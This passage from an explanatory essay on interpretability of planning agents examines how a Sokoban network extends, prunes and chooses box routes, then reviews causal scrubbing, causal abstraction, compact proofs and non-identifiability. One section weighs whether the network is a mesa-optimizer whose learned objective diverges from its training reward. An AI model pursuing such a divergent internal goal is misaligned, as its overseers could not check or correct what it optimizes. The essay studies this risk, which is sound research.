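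These first pieces are guesses, because a single linear kernel adds up its inputs from different squares, so its response to a box can't depend on whether the way is clear. The recurrent kernels have to lengthen the useful pieces and remove the rest.

### Extending it

The plan-extension kernels connect path channels to one another, across layers and from tick to tick. Suppose the network represents that a box will leave a certain square to the right. The kernels then add activation in these places:

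| Kernel | Where it adds activation | Why this fits the game |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | "right" at the next square to the right | the box arrives there and can keep going |
| Backward | "right" at the square to the left | the box may have come from there |
| Forward turn | "up" or "down" at the next square to the right | the box can change direction once it arrives |
| Backward turn | "up" at the square below, "down" at the square above | the box may have come from there before turning |

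The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it. The weaker activation for a turn takes effect only then.

The clean patterns come from averages over many kernels. In their appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues print the individual kernels connecting box-down channels to other box-down channels, and they say that many show the ideal pattern but most do not. But when several input channels carry the same route, a gate adds up their contributions, so the sum of their kernels matters more than any one of them. However, the published averages also run over different output channels, which the network never adds together in this way. Extension probably describes well what the kernels do together, though most individual kernels also do something else.

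### A corridor worked by hand

This example uses invented numbers. A corridor has eight squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 8. The correct plan is "right" on squares 1 to 7. The encoder sets the activations of squares 1 and 7 to 1 and keeps them there. At each pass, an empty square receives 0.8 of the activation of any neighbor that is already active.

| Pass | Sq. 1 | Sq. 2 | Sq. 3 | Sq. 4 | Sq. 5 | Sq. 6 | Sq. 7 |
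|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

Square 4 gets 0.51 from each side, so its activation jumps when the two halves meet. Growing from both ends also halves the distance each side has to cover.

These rules don't stop the route at its ends. The forward kernel would also write 0.8 on the target itself, and the backward kernel would write 0.8 on the square behind the box. Taufeeque and colleagues found what cancels these values in L1H13, a channel for pushes to the right. When they applied the extension kernels to a finished route in L0H17, the result extended onto squares at both ends where the route should have stopped. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled this by adding negative amounts on those squares. Walls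 and squares next to boxes receive negative contributions of the same kind.

### Why large boards fail, and what scaling the weights does

In the corridor, activation shrinks by a fifth with every square. This hardly matters over seven squares, but a route that grows from only one end retains 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.035, of its initial activation after 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues report that on boards much larger than those the real network trained on, its routes also fade out after 10 to 15 squares, probably because training never required kernels strong enough to carry them farther.

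The researchers used two families of large test levels. The first is a zig-zag of long alleys, which the network solves up to 15×15 but fails from 16×16 on. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that no number of thinking steps helps at the larger sizes. Fading activation would explain this, since extra steps can't extend a route whose end has no activation left to pass on. In the second family, the obvious route is a dead end. The network solves this level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

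Multiplying all the kernels that read the hidden state by 1.2 fixed many of these failures. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and, according to the appendix, the dead-end level up to 40×40. Scaling every weight in the network, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

The corridor shows why a modest factor helps and a larger one does harm:

| Factor | Share passed to the next square | Left after 15 squares | After one circuit of an 8-square loop |
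|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.035 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

At a factor of 1.4, each square passes on more activation than it received, and activation grows until the squashing functions cap it. A closed loop of squares then sustains its own activation, and a negative signal from a wall may be too weak to break the loop. This matches what happened on a 40×40 board at the same factor, where the route got stuck in a loop and could not back out, while activations elsewhere changed erratically from step to step.

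The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solves the 40×40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing. The appendix is more believable because it includes a picture of the failed run, but anyone repeating the experiment should try both factors.

The arithmetic isn't a measurement either, because the real network has no single share that each square passes on. The scaled kernels feed i, j and o, which then multiply one another, so a factor of 1.2 on the weights can change the activation by more or less than 1.2. The network's own final layer only fits a 10×10 board, so for the large-board tests the researchers replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that agrees with the original action 77.9% of the time. The probe may have caused some of the failures on large boards. However, pictures of the path channels show routes fading in the original network and lasting longer after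 scaling, which the probe can't have caused.

Scaling is among the better tests of the explanation. If particular weights are too weak to carry a route far, scaling them up should repair a specific failure. The researchers could not have identified which weights to change from decoded plans alone.

### Backing out of a dead end

A route that runs into a wall has to disappear so that another can replace it. The extension kernels also remove blocked routes, because they carry negative activation in the same way as positive activation.

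In the invented corridor, a wall on square 5 makes a route fade from its blocked end toward its start. Suppose the wall has an activation of −1 and a route from the box has reached square 4, with the values 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. On the next pass, square 4 receives 0.51 from the left and −0.8 from the wall, and falls to −0.29. Square 3 then receives 0.64 from the left and −0.23 from square 4, and falls from 0.64 to 0.41.

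Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in the 20×20 dead-end level. A route grew backward from the target to a fork, where one branch continued straight up and the other required a turn. The straight branch had the stronger activation, so it grew first. It extended up to a wall, turned, and continued until it reached a second wall. In L2H9, the long-term channel for pushes to the right, the o gate is strongly negative at walls. The negative value spread back along the route and weakened the straight branch at the fork. The branch with the turn then became active and grew until it connected to the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the straight branch stayed active, and the network planned a push through the wall.

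The test on 512 levels from the steering section, in which the researchers made a planned square's negative neighbor positive, supports the same conclusion, so it is less likely that the single level was a lucky example. The change worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to competition between directions and to avoiding pushes that would get a box stuck, both of which also use negative values in short-term channels. They did not filter out those cases, so this explanation remains a guess.

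The intervention changes −0.6 to +0.6, which removes a signal that suppresses the route and adds one that supports it. The added support alone might keep the planned square active. Setting the neighbor's value to zero would separate the two effects. The result still shows that the neighbor's value controls the route, but 85.1% may overstate how often the wall's negative signal was needed to remove the route.

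### Competition between directions

A box often has several possible routes, and the agent can push it in only one direction at a time. Among the short-term path channels, each direction has positive connections to itself and negative connections to the other directions at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels are not part of it, so a push planned for later can stay in memory while a different push is about to happen at the same square.

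By the end of training, the weight of a direction's connection to itself averages about 0.5, and the weights of its connections to other directions average about −0.2. These weights are enough to turn a slight lead into a clear win. Suppose "down" has an activation of 1 and "right" 0.9, and nothing else affects them. After one pass, "down" is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32 and "right" is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. After the third pass, they are 0.043 and 0.009, and on the fourth, "right" turns negative. In the real network, the encoder and the extension kernels keep supplying activation, so the winner's activation stays high instead of shrinking.

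To test the mechanism, the researchers built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, with similar activations. By the second step, "down" had won at the box's square, apparently only because its connection to itself is slightly stronger. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, neither route suppressed the other and both stayed active.

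This result is clean because the experiment removes specific weights and tests for a specific predicted failure. However, it comes from one level built to produce a tie, so it doesn't show how often competition decides the route in ordinary play, where one option may fade at a wall before the other has to suppress it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at when competition appears in training, and describe a sharp transition by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through. Their measure is

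(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" the average weight between directions. It equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small the two weights are. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 score the same as 0.5 and −0.2. The sharp rise therefore shows when the weights took on the right signs. By the researchers' own account, their size kept growing for the rest of training, so the mechanism probably gained its strength more gradually than the curve suggests.

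### From a route to a move

The agent has to convert a box's path into its own moves. To push a box down, it has to stand on the square above the box. A kernel from L1H17, which represents boxes moving down, to L1H18, which represents the agent moving down, makes this conversion by shifting the activation up one square. L1H17 is negative where a box will go down, and positive kernels carry that negative sign into both the i and o gates. The product of the two gates is positive, so L1H18 ends up positive.

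The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which stop at boxes and at the agent. These channels copy the box routes and fill in the walk from the agent to the box.

The network then has to select one move from the whole route. The next-action channels subtract box-movement activation from agent-movement activation, which leaves a strong value at the agent's square. A signal marking the agent's position also arrives there at the first of the three ticks, and activation for each direction reduces activation for the other three. By the second tick, the channel for the next move is strongly active at the agent's square. Pooling then spreads the channel's maximum over the board for the final layer to read.

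After a move, the new picture shows the agent, and perhaps a box, one square farther on. Merged encoder kernels respond to them with the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the move just made. This also allows a second push from the same square to follow the first. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. The long-term "down" channel L0H14 feeds the short-term "down" channel L1H17 through its o gate the whole time. While the push to the right is still due, L0H9 keeps L1H17's j gate nearly closed, as in the example where j was 0.05. Once that push is over, L0H9 is no longer active, so the j gate opens and the later push moves into the short-term channel.

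### Short routes without a measure of length

The Sokoban agent's network may never compare route lengths, even though the agent usually takes short routes, as expected when each step lowers its reward by 0.1. When Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, in the test described earlier, the 13-square route beat the 7-square one, although it takes six more pushes and so lowers the reward by a further 0.6. They attribute this to the straight extension kernels, which completed the longer route with a higher activation.

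They conclude that the activations "do not capture plan length at all" and that short routes win in ordinary play because they connect sooner. The second claim is well supported, at least on this level, but the first goes too far. On large boards, activation fades with distance, so a long route that the network builds for itself should often be weaker than a short one by the time it connects. The experiment skipped the stage at which the longer route would have faded, because both routes were written into the hidden state by hand. It therefore shows only that the network doesn't penalize a long route that is already there. Testing whether activation carries information about length in ordinary play would require letting the network build both routes and recording the strength of each when it connects.

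The difference matters when one route has a head start, either because the encoder fills in more of it or because part of it is left over from an earlier plan. The agent may then take that route even if a shorter one exists, which someone who assumed that the network minimizes steps would not predict.

### Does the network contain a transition model?

The extension kernels are the evidence that the network contains a transition model. A box that moves right arrives at the next square to the right, and the forward kernel activates exactly that square. The stopping signals keep most routes out of walls, and the encoder updates the plan after each move. These facts also hold on untested boards because they are in the weights.

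But the kernels predict where one box goes, not what the board looks like afterward. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network handles each box separately and has no unified representation of a state. A full model of Sokoban would record that a pushed box frees one square and blocks another, which can open or close the way for other boxes. It would also include the condition that the agent can get behind a box before each push, which the extension kernels lack. The researchers mention heuristics that keep boxes from getting stuck but don't explain how these work.

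Some failures fit this gap. In one training level that Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, the agent pushes a box onto a target, takes it off to make room for a second box, and then keeps swapping the two. They say such cases are rare and that the network usually resolves dependencies between boxes, so it must have some way to coordinate them in a part of the network that they have not explained.

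The early version's title refers to "a transition model", but in the abstract of the conference version, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the kernels represent part of one. The evidence supports this narrower claim.

### Is path activation a value function?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of activation in the path channels acts like a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. When a route meets a wall, a signal spreads from the wall along the route and weakens its activation, much as a search program passes a poor result back up its tree of moves. Where two directions conflict, the one with the stronger activation wins. The wall and competition experiments both show that activation strength determines which route survives.

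Activation is therefore a score for choosing between routes, but it need not estimate reward. A difference in weights unrelated to which route is better broke the tie between down and right in favor of down. The 13-square route won although it would earn less. The researchers also observed that moving the agent one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan wins in ways that don't match the best plan. These results are easier to understand if activation measures how well supported a route currently is.

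The network does output an ordinary value estimate, which was used in training. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict it. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7% of its variation, and probes that read only the average of each channel explained 95.2 to 99.5%. Probes on single squares, which had failed to reveal a value for each plan, explained 41.0 to 79.2%. The researchers suggest that the network roughly counts the squares on its planned path. If so, information about the plan's length goes into the value estimate, but there is no evidence so far that the network uses it to choose between routes.

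*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, weakens the claim to "sort of a value function". That description is fair if "value" means only a number that determines which option survives, but still too strong if it means expected reward.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The boldest claim uses the term "mesa-optimizer", from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They worry that its internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on, and that the difference may show only in new situations.

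Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. An agent's solve rate therefore can't show whether it is an optimizer, but an analysis of its weights can help to.

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. It had no built-in search, but after training it extends several partial routes at once, dropping some and keeping others. They interpret the path activations as its learned value function. They also find that the network ignores the length of a route, which the training reward does not, and they consider this difference benign.

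Whether this counts as search depends on how much comparison one requires. Their slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network considers many pieces of plans, but it chooses between them locally. Directions compete within a single square, and a wall weakens the squares beside it. The explanation includes no step that scores complete plans and compares them. Still, many local choices may produce a good plan for the whole board, and the network solves most levels, so it is reasonable to argue that search can be distributed in this way.

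The requirement for an explicit objective is harder to meet. Completed routes lead to targets because encoder kernels start paths at targets and other signals stop paths there. These weights amount to the goal of getting boxes onto targets, but no separate part of the network represents that goal and evaluates plans against it. An analyst could test for an explicit objective by writing a false target into the channels that mark targets. If routes, stopping signals and the value estimate all moved to the new square, the analyst could at least locate and change the objective. If only some of them moved, the objective would be spread over the weights and hard to call explicit.

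Calling the Sokoban network a learned optimizer tells us little about it if the term also covers a simpler maze-solving network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about earlier work at FAR AI, the organization behind the Sokoban analysis, describes such a network. It was trained with labeled examples to mark the path between two points in a 9×9 maze, then run on a 33×33 one. Judging from its output at each iteration, the network marks the two endpoints as positive and dead ends as negative, and spreads both through the corridors until only the path remains. The post calls it technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but not a very useful example, because its range of goals is so limited. These mazes contain only one path, so the network has no alternatives to rank.

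Other writers have described cases in between. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers using a formula. Because it doesn't search, it has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense, even though it represents an objective. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that current networks may resemble a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who relies on heuristics shaped by earlier search. The Sokoban network does more than either, since it builds routes step by step, retreats from dead ends and plays better when given more time.

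The network is therefore a good example of learned planning but a weak example of a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one. The practical hope behind calling it a mesa-optimizer was that researchers could find a network's goal, check it and correct it. Researchers did find one way in which this network's choices depart from its reward, but they found it by building a test level and observing which route the network chose, not by reading a stored objective. Nobody has yet shown that the network has a stored objective.

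## Testing the explanation as a whole

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed their explanation of the Sokoban network part by part. They edited path channels, reversed the negative values at walls and cut the connections between competing directions, each time leaving the rest of the network unchanged. All of these experiments can succeed even if the explanation is badly incomplete, because the untouched parts may perform computations that the explanation omits.

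Small errors in the steps of an explanation also compound. Suppose an explanation has five steps, and each describes the network correctly on 90% of levels. If the errors are independent, all five steps are right on only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of levels.

Researchers also tend to test a mechanism in situations where it should matter most, as in the competition and backtracking tests. These tests show that the mechanism exists, but not how much the agent relies on it in ordinary play.

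### From predictions to proofs

Predicting what the agent will do in new situations is the weakest test of a whole explanation, because rival explanations often make the same predictions. Someone who knows that the Sokoban agent pushes boxes to targets by short routes can predict most of its play without knowing anything about its channels.

Predicting where the agent will fail is harder. Anyone who thinks the agent is a good player will expect it to succeed nearly everywhere, so correctly predicting a particular failure is evidence for a more specific explanation.

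A stronger test is to replace everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the agent still behaves the same way, the omitted parts don't matter, at least on the inputs tested. But an explanation that passes this test on 300 out of 300 levels could still fail on about 1% of all levels, and only a proof can cover every input.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test whether the omitted parts matter. The analyst states which features of the input each part of the network depends on, then randomizes everything else.

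Take an invented policy with two channels. It either pushes a box right or waits. Let t be 1 if the target is to the right and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 if a wall is in the way and 0 otherwise. Channel 1 has the activation c₁ = t and channel 2 has c₂ = w. The policy computes

score = c₁ − c₂ − 0.5

and pushes right if the score is positive, which happens only when there is a target to the right and no wall. Suppose the target is to the right on half of all boards, and a wall is in the way on a tenth of them, independently.

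An analyst who has overlooked the walls might propose that channel 1 tracks the target, that the policy pushes toward the target, and that channel 2 is irrelevant. This explanation predicts the wrong action only when there is both a target to the right and a wall, so it is right on 95% of boards. To scrub it, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Write the explanation as a graph, which here runs from the target's position to channel 1 to the action.
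2. For each test board, pick another board with the target on the same side and copy channel 1's activation from it. If channel 1 depends only on the target, this changes nothing.
3. Copy channel 2's activation from a board picked completely at random, since the explanation treats this channel as irrelevant.
4. Run the rest of the network on the mixture and compare the action with the original one.

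The action changes when the target is to the right and the random board differs from the test board in whether it has a wall. This happens on 0.5 × (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9%, of boards, so the scrubbed policy agrees with the original on 91%. If the analyst randomized both channels, the two would still agree on 50.5% of boards by chance. A fairer score is therefore

recovered = (scrubbed − random) / (original − random) = (91 − 50.5) / (100 − 50.5) = 0.82.

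The correct explanation is that channel 2 tracks the wall. When the analyst tests it by copying channel 2 only from boards with the same value of w, no action changes.

In a deeper network, the analyst repeats the procedure backward from the output, picking new inputs for each part that feeds into another. One run may then combine activations from dozens of inputs, which risks putting the network in an unnatural state, as all such swaps do.

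Causal scrubbing catches dependencies that an explanation omits, but not unnecessary ones that it includes. Suppose the analyst claims that both channels depend on every detail of the board. Only the test board itself matches in every detail, so the swaps change nothing and the score is perfect. A high score is strong evidence for an explanation only if the analyst could randomize a lot under it.

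### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests whether a network behaves like a simpler algorithm when an analyst intervenes on both. For the two-channel policy, the algorithm could have variables T for the target and W for the wall, and the rule "push right if T = 1 and W = 0".

The analyst matches T with channel 1 and W with channel 2, then picks two boards. Suppose the base board has a target to the right and no wall, and the source board has a wall. The analyst runs the policy on the base board but copies channel 2's activation from the source board, then makes the corresponding change in the algorithm by setting W to 1. The policy's score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the policy waits, and the algorithm also waits. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the policy and the algorithm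 agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

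The algorithm can be much smaller than the network. In one example, a network with 13 variables implements a circuit with seven. Two hidden units together represent one variable of the circuit, and four others correspond to nothing in it.

For the explanation that overlooks walls, the algorithm is just "push right if T = 1". When the analyst swaps channel 1, the policy and this algorithm disagree only if the new value of T is 1 and the base board has a wall, which is 5% of the time:

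| Explanation of the two-channel policy | Predicts the action | Same action after scrubbing | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target matters | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| The target and the wall matter | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The interchange test is more lenient here because it leaves channel 2 intact, whereas scrubbing randomizes it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that interchange accuracy doesn't fully implement causal abstraction, which also requires a causal justification for leaving components out.

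### Partial use on reinforcement learning agents

No published work fully applies either method to the maze agent or the Sokoban agents. It is less clear whether any does so for another reinforcement learning agent.

Mini and colleagues came closest, using causal scrubbing to test whether the eleven cheese-tracking channels depend only on the cheese's position. They generated a separate donor maze for each channel, so one run could combine channels from eleven mazes. This is stricter than taking all eleven from the same maze, because channels from separate mazes share only the cheese's position. As described earlier, the swap still affected the policy when the position matched. But they left the other 117 channels intact, so they tested what the eleven channels carry, not whether those channels account for the agent's pursuit of cheese.

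Taufeeque and colleagues compare their work with studies of language models by the size of each explanation's causal graph. They also draw a diagram of the planning circuit, but it shows path channels from the first layer only, and they did not test it with causal scrubbing or interchange interventions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso coauthored both this Sokoban study and the causal scrubbing proposal, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason.

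A more likely reason is that the Sokoban explanation isn't precise enough to scrub. It identifies which squares of a path channel should be active but not how active. An analyst following it would replace an activation of 0.9 with one of 0.4 from another level where the agent plans the same move. Competition between routes depends on these differences, so the scrubbed network might pick the wrong route even if the explanation is right about everything it covers.

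### Compact proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed turning an explanation of a network into a proof that its performance meets some minimum level. They studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. If a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

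An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The analyst can check that behavior on pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096, and then calculate the most that the rest of the network could disturb the answer. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared their length with the accuracy they guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

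This makes the cost of an omission measurable. Suppose the two-channel policy has an extra term e that the analyst can't explain:

score = c₁ − c₂ − 0.5 + e

The score without e is always at least 0.5 away from zero. If the analyst can show that e always lies between −0.3 and 0.3, then e can't change any action, and the proof works without explaining e. If the analyst can only show that e lies between −0.6 and 0.6, the proof fails on the boards where the score without e is 0.5 away from zero, even if e is almost always tiny in practice.

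These worst cases accumulate from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of unexplained noise as a key obstacle, and it would be severe in a recurrent agent. Suppose an unexplained disturbance of 0.01 can grow by a factor of 1.5 at each layer. DRC(3,3) makes nine layer passes per move, so the upper bound on the disturbance is 0.38 after one move and about 15 after two, which is too loose to guarantee anything. The real disturbances may mostly cancel out, but we can't assume that in a worst-case proof.

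Checking every input is impractical because even an empty 8×8 room with four boxes, four targets and one player has about 24 trillion arrangements, and real levels also have inner walls. Taufeeque and colleagues accordingly list the compact-proofs work among studies of tiny toy models.

### How the two main explanations fare

| Test | Maze network | 10×10 Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new behavior | Edits to the cheese-tracking channels attract the agent, but less reliably than real cheese | Edits to path channels usually change moves as predicted |
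| Predict failures | The channels don't predict when the agent will ignore cheese, though distances in the maze partly do | Fading routes account for failures on very large boards |
| Replace everything irrelevant | Not done | Done for memory only, with a 10.5% fall in solve rate |
| Prove a bound | Not done | Not done |

The Sokoban explanation accounts for failures better. Taufeeque and colleagues already knew in 2024 that the network fails on large zig-zag levels, so the fading routes explained this failure rather than predicting it. The explanation did predict that strengthening certain kernels would repair the failure, and this worked on many of the levels.

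The maze researchers know from behavioral statistics which mazes make the agent ignore the cheese, but nobody has connected this knowledge to the eleven channels. A complete explanation would show how the distance from the cheese to the corner enters the computation and weakens the effect of the cheese.

### What remains unexplained in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues list two kinds of behavior that their explanation can't account for. One is the switching between boxes mentioned earlier. They say switching shortens the agent's walk, but they don't explain how or when the network decides to switch.

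This is a large gap, because a map of box routes leaves the order of pushes mostly open. If each of the four boxes needs five pushes, there are about 11.7 billion ways to interleave the pushes. Many are impossible because a box blocks the way or the agent can't reach the side it needs to push from, and the separate channels for near and distant moves narrow the choice further. But the agent's switching between boxes saves steps, so it probably isn't random, and some part of the network must produce it.

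The other unexplained behavior is the network's sensitivity to seemingly irrelevant details, such as the agent's exact square. The known mechanisms make this sensitivity unsurprising. The encoder adds activation near the agent, and competition between plans amplifies a slight lead, so a small change could decide which of several closely matched plans wins. But the explanation doesn't predict which plan will win in a given level.

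An analyst could test whether the known mechanisms are enough by building a simplified planner from the labeled channels and their typical kernels. The planner and the network would then play pairs of levels that differ only in the agent's starting square. If both changed their plans on the same pairs, the explanation would account for the apparent irrelevance. If not, something else in the network would have to be responsible.

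### What remains unexplained in the maze

Mini and colleagues infer that the maze network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms from the difference in effect between their edits and real cheese. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Each edit set one activation per channel to a fixed value, whereas real cheese produces a pattern of activations that differs between channels. Part of the difference in effect may therefore come from imperfect edits to the right channels.

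All 128 channels at that point in the network come from the same layer and are the only input to the later layers. Any information about the cheese that the eleven channels lack must therefore pass through the other 117, perhaps as a weak signal or as a pattern spread over several channels.

To find out how much the other 117 channels contribute, an analyst could replace their activations with those from the same maze without cheese, leaving the eleven channels as they are. The walls and the agent's position would stay the same, so the agent could still navigate. If it went for the cheese as often as before, the eleven channels would be enough. Otherwise, restoring the 117 channels in small groups would show which of them matter.

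The explanation also covers much less of the agent's attraction to the corner. Mini and colleagues found a vector that strengthens it but did not identify channels that track the corner. They do not explain why, in some mazes, the agent goes to neither the corner nor the cheese.

### Evidence from training checkpoints

If a mechanism produces a behavior, the two should appear at about the same time in training. Bush and colleagues found this in the checkpoints described earlier, which cover the first 50 million of the 8×8 network's 250 million training steps. Thinking steps helped the agent more as its plans became easier to decode.

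The pattern held for plans decoded from any of the three layers. The agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the same point as its decoded plans began to improve during that time. This timing is more informative than the overall correlation because it connects the benefit to what the network does during the extra steps.

In the 10×10 network, the weights behind the competition between directions stayed near zero for the first 10 million of 2 billion training steps and had the right signs by 19 million. Taufeeque and colleagues write that plan extension and competition emerge in distinct phases, but they report measurements only for competition and don't compare those measurements with the agent's behavior at the same checkpoints.

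Most abilities improve together early in training, so timing can only support an explanation that has other evidence. Comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next would be more informative. If plans became much easier to decode between 12 and 13 million steps, the benefit from thinking time should jump in the same interval.

Timing evidence is better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If the agent had benefited from thinking time long before a probe could decode any plan, the decoded plans would be unlikely to have caused the benefit, unless the network stored its early plans in a form the probe missed. Bush and colleagues' explanation could have failed this test, but many other explanations would also have passed it.

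### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass every test. Researchers call this non-identifiability, a term from statistics for when the data can't determine a model's parameters.

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's units with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

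As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation.

These numbers don't carry over directly to game-playing agents. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation can easily fit all of them, while a Sokoban explanation has to fit the agent's behavior on a vast number of boards. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A policy network does much more than that, which may reduce the number further, but it is also far larger, which may increase it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

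Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction. An analyst can use a function, called an alignment map, to recombine all the activations in a layer before matching them with an algorithm's variables, so a variable doesn't have to correspond to particular units. They show that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer preserves every difference between inputs and could produce any of the outputs.

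In such cases, the map itself runs the algorithm. If the hidden state preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the right answer and produce a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. Probes have the same problem when they are powerful enough to solve the task themselves.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice, using language models and the task of completing a sentence with the right name. With a complex map, they got 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data. With linear maps, accuracy followed the model's real ability more closely and was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

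The two-channel policy has a rival explanation of this kind. Let E be 1 if t and w are equal and 0 otherwise. The rule "push right if T = 1 and E = 0" always gives the same action as the original rule. An analyst can match it to the network by relabeling the pair (c₁, c₂) as (c₁, E). To set E to 1 on a board with a target to the right, the analyst sets c₂ to 1, and the policy waits, as the rule predicts. All other swaps agree as well, so both explanations score 100%. The rival fails if each variable must match a single channel. On a board with neither a target to the right nor a wall, E is 1 but c₂ is 0. If the analyst copies c₂ from there to a board with a target and no wall, the rule predicts that the policy will wait, but it still pushes right.

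The choice of allowed maps therefore matters as much as the test. Geiger and colleagues connect this to an old philosophical objection that almost any physical system computes almost anything if every map counts. They argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction. The failure on new names supports their argument, since a map that works only on familiar inputs has probably learned the answers.

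Requiring the map to be linear only partly solves the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the analyst is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) avoids part of the problem by testing whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. That could show whether two agents work alike without explaining how either works.

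The maze and Sokoban researchers mostly read single channels, which is about the least flexible map possible, so their results are less exposed to this problem than those from trained maps. They still had some freedom, since Taufeeque and colleagues tried 25 shifts for each channel and accepted either sign, which gives a channel 50 ways to fit a given label. Their analysis of the weights also rules out rival explanations that a test of behavior would fail to rule out, because a rival has to fit the kernels as well.

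How much a rival explanation matters depends on what it predicts. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results. The two rules for the two-channel policy are harmless for the same reason. Rival explanations matter more when they predict different results in untested cases, and the two accounts of the Sokoban agent's preference for short routes can do so when a long route has a head start.

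### A checklist for published explanations

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and could prove false. These questions help in judging whether an explanation of an agent does so:

- Which behavior does the explanation cover, and on what share of ordinary episodes does that behavior occur?
- Did the researchers make any predictions before running the test, including at least one about a failure?
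- How well does a simple rival do on the same test, such as "the agent takes the shortest route"?
- When an edit changed the agent's behavior, how often did a random edit of the same size do so?
- Did anyone replace the parts that the explanation leaves out, and how much performance did the agent lose?
- How many shifts, signs, edit strengths or alignment maps did the researchers try, and did the final choice work on new levels?
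- What do the researchers admit they can't explain, and could it affect the cases that matter to the reader?

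## Repeating the analysis on other agents, and automating it

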